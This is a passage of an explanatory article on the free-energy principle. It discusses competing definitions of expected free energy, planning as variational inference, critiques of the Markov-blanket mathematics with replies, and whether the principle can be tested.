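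This argument needs a definition of future free energy, and there is more than one candidate. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, looked for a version that keeps two properties of F. It had to be a KL divergence between a posterior and a generative model, and it had to be an upper bound on surprisal, the quantity that the principle says systems minimise. They arrived at the free energy of the future,

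FEF = −E[ln p̃(o | s)] + expected information gain

where p̃ is a model biased towards the agent's preferences. The information gain now has a plus sign, so the agent tries to learn as little as possible. It is the complexity term of ordinary perception.

The cue maze shows the effect. The table uses the earlier preferences (treat 0.80, nothing 0.18, shock 0.02) and, in the last column, includes them in the likelihood.

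| Action | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the cue | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 2.41 |
| Enter the left arm | 2.07 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 2.76 |
| Stay | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

A rat that minimises the free energy of the future stays where it is. If the preferences are instead a prior over outcomes, the free energy of the future reduces to the values in the first column, and looking scores the same as staying. Neither version gives the rat a reason to prefer the cue.

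For the same biased model, the expected free energy G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is built into the definition of G and does not come from variational inference. Subtracting it also normally makes G smaller than the expected surprisal. For the cue, G is 1.02 and the expected surprisal is 1.71. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more without making its future observations any less surprising.

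Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) provides another route, in which an information gain appears in the equations for a system at steady state. The internal and active states reduce a surprisal that combines two opposing tendencies, to couple to the external states and to resist their dispersive effects. Millidge and colleagues object that steady-state arguments move the problem elsewhere, because one must then justify the steady-state quantity as an objective. This route also depends on the disputed mathematics of Markov blankets.

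Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. It includes the information gain and becomes ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so an agent could minimise one quantity for both perceiving and planning. But it also rewards unpredictable observations. In the maze, a cue that is right only half the time would score 1.02, the same as a perfect cue, because an unpredictable reading counts as much as an informative one.

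#### Planning as variational inference

In April 2025, a group centred on Eindhoven University of Technology published the first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. It includes an "Expected Free Energy theorem", which keeps F as the only cost and changes the generative model. For a plan u, hidden states x, observations y and unknown features of the world θ (such as the location of the treat), it adds three epistemic priors:

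p̃(u) = exp(H[q(x|u)])

p̃(x) = exp(−H[q(y|x)])

p̃(y,x) = exp(KL[q(θ|y,x) || q(θ|x)])

H is entropy, so the priors favour plans that keep many states open, states with reliable observations, and observations that teach the agent about θ. Minimising F in the enlarged model then gives

F = average G of the plans + complexity

The agent plans with expected free energy, although it only ever minimises F.

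The theorem answers the objection that planning needs its own cost function, but it does not show that the principle requires an agent to seek information. The group chose the three priors because they produce G. The same method would work for any other cost function c(u), because a prior of exp(−c(u)) gives a free energy equal to the average of c(u) plus complexity. A designer could, for example, use it to derive an aversion to left turns from free energy.

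The epistemic priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the belief the agent is inferring, whereas an ordinary prior is in place before inference. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and avoid it by replacing the priors with the entropy terms they add. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites the priors in the same way. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) applies this approach to agents with three groups of unknown parameters.

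The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* tests what epistemic priors contribute. In 200 episodes of a T-shaped maze with a cue, the agent with these priors visited the cue and reached the reward every time. Two versions without them never visited the cue and reached the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes.

DoorKey, a grid world from a standard test suite, is harder. The agent sees only a 3×3 patch around itself and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, as did a version with only the planning correction, which penalises the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. An agent with neither succeeded in 4. A drive for information added nothing here because the key and door come into view as the agent moves around.

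These derivations are useful in practice, though they settle little about the principle. If planning is ordinary inference, a program can split the work into many small local updates and stop early with a usable plan.

### Objections to the mathematics

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that different papers define a Markov blanket differently. One definition restricts direct influences, so that external states can act on internal ones only through the blanket. The other requires internal states μ and external states η to be independent given the blanket b, so that p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b). They proved by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

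The thermometer shows how this can happen. The room acts on the bulb and the bulb acts on the mercury, so the room and the mercury do not influence each other directly. But the mercury lags behind the bulb. If the mercury is warmer than expected from the bulb's present temperature, the bulb has probably been cooling, which suggests that the room is cold. The mercury therefore carries information about the room that the bulb's present state does not. In a simple version, the room drifts towards a fixed average, the bulb towards the room and the mercury towards the bulb, all at the same rate and with equal noise. For a given bulb temperature, the correlation between room and mercury is then about −0.04, which is small, but the formula requires it to be zero.

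The "free energy lemma" holds that the internal and active states move as if they were descending a free energy defined by a belief about the external states that depends only on the internal states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket and for which no such free energy exists. The original argument also includes the inference that the belief must equal the true posterior because the divergence between them does not change as the internal states move, but a constant divergence can still be large. Biehl and colleagues concluded that the interpretation in terms of Bayesian inference was not sufficiently justified.

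The problems with the lemma do not rule out that the general ideas are worth pursuing, and they do not affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Friston's maze rat and Tani's robots are models of this kind, so they would work just as well if the lemma were false.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of the observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that the two definitions differ and restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both, a condition they say early papers did not make explicit. They also specify that a belief corresponds to the average internal state for a given blanket state, a point missing from the critique. In their view, a large divergence from the true posterior is not a problem, because free energy only has to be an upper bound on surprisal. Descent on free energy is then an approximation that holds if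 the divergence changes slowly enough.

The reply repairs the argument by narrowing the principle. It now covers only those systems with a boundary whose influences and steady state meet further conditions, so it matters how many real systems meet them.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied this question in the simplest case, linear systems with random noise and weak coupling. They found that the conditions on the blanket and the solenoidal flow hold only for a narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet these conditions need a symmetry between perception and action that is rare in living things. In the thermometer, the unwanted correlation would vanish if the mercury and the bulb affected each other equally, and the bulb and the room did too, but a thermometer barely affects the room.

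Aguilera and colleagues also object to a step that equates the rate of change of an average state with the average of the rates of change. The two can differ when the present state depends on the system's history.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcome the critique and accept that it identified an ambiguity in the equations for a system's most probable state, but argue that it misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes more. He finds the derivations he discusses largely correct and considers the version of the principle based on momentary states inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version based on paths, or whole histories of a system, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

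The thermometer gives some reason to think this could work. An observer who knew the bulb's entire temperature history would learn nothing more about the room from the mercury, despite its lag. So a blanket that fails at each moment can hold over the whole history. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that the rest of the argument works for paths.

In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Friston's collaborator Lancelot Da Costa recalls realising as a student that the free-energy principle was a physicist's intuition that did not yet have rigorous foundations, despite considerable progress. Much of the thesis is an attempt to provide them.

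#### What a blanket is

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues raise a different objection, which would remain even if the mathematics were flawless. In statistics, a Markov blanket is the set of variables in a model that shields one variable from all the others, a term introduced by Judea Pearl. A meteorologist can identify the blanket of a variable in a weather model without supposing that the atmosphere contains a physical boundary. In Friston's work, the blanket also marks the physical boundary between an organism and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone cannot justify this step, and they call the physical kind a "Friston blanket" to distinguish it from Pearl's. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* uses this name for an agent's sensors and actuators.

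Friston, Da Costa and Parr define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket. The definition is consistent, but it cannot show that the blankets in a model coincide with the boundaries biologists care about. A modeller who describes a cell with different variables may find a different blanket, or none. The designer of a robot does not have this problem, because the robot's cameras and motors are designed to be its interface with the world.

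### Whether the principle can be tested

If every system that persists minimises free energy, no observation of a persisting system could count against the principle. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* presents this objection through an invented dialogue between a critic and a Bayesian theorist. The critic argues that the idea loses its empirical content if everything from bacteria to candle flames performs Bayesian inference, and the theorist replies that universality is not a drawback. The article supports the critic's view and warns against treating a theory's flexibility as evidence for it.

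Friston argues that the free-energy principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability is not a clear goal for it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) reports this argument and adds that active inference, the process theory of how a brain or other system carries out the inference, is falsifiable. The distinction is reasonable, since no experiment could refute Bayes' rule, but one could show that people don't follow it when judging the size of a piece of food.

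But a principle that no experiment can refute also gains no support when an experiment succeeds. Its value then depends on whether it leads to process theories that people would not otherwise have found. Kearney's own work is an example of how the principle can connect ideas, giving active inference and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, a common mathematical basis. The work also shows that active inference is mathematically dual to a method of maximising entropy under constraints for systems with random noise. A system that fits one description will therefore fit the other, so a good fit proves little.

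Supporters often compare the free-energy principle with Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive the equations of motion for many systems. Physicists do not test Hamilton's principle by itself either. They add a formula for the energies of a particular system, such as a pendulum, and test the motion this predicts. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of the comparison, in which the two principles are equivalent and cover the same phenomena, from a weak one, in which they are only analogous. It rejects the idea that the free-energy principle is a new Hamilton's principle. An analogy can explain why a principle may be useful without being testable, but it is not evidence for the free-energy principle in the way that successful predictions are evidence for mechanics.

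Biologists still use the principle while this dispute goes on. *Minimization of prediction errors during cerebral embryogenesis and the emergence of agency* discusses, in light of the controversy, its authors' earlier work on how the cortex organises itself before birth. According to the paper, the principle depends on the idea that any system behind a boundary evolves until its environment perturbs it as little as possible. Testing that idea on a growing brain would require a specific model of which signals the cells exchange and how their connections change in response.

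A process theory can make a prediction that could turn out wrong if the agent's preferences are fixed in advance. Suppose researchers measured a person's preferences in choices without uncertainty, then offered them the useless cue from the earlier example, which shows which of two lamps is lit in the next room. If the person's model includes the lamps, expected free energy predicts that they will give up a small reward to see the cue, which a pure reward maximiser would not do. If the researchers could adjust the preferences after seeing the result, either choice would fit the theory. If people did give up the reward, this would support the idea that they value information for its own sake, but a reinforcement learning agent with the same information bonus would make the same choice.
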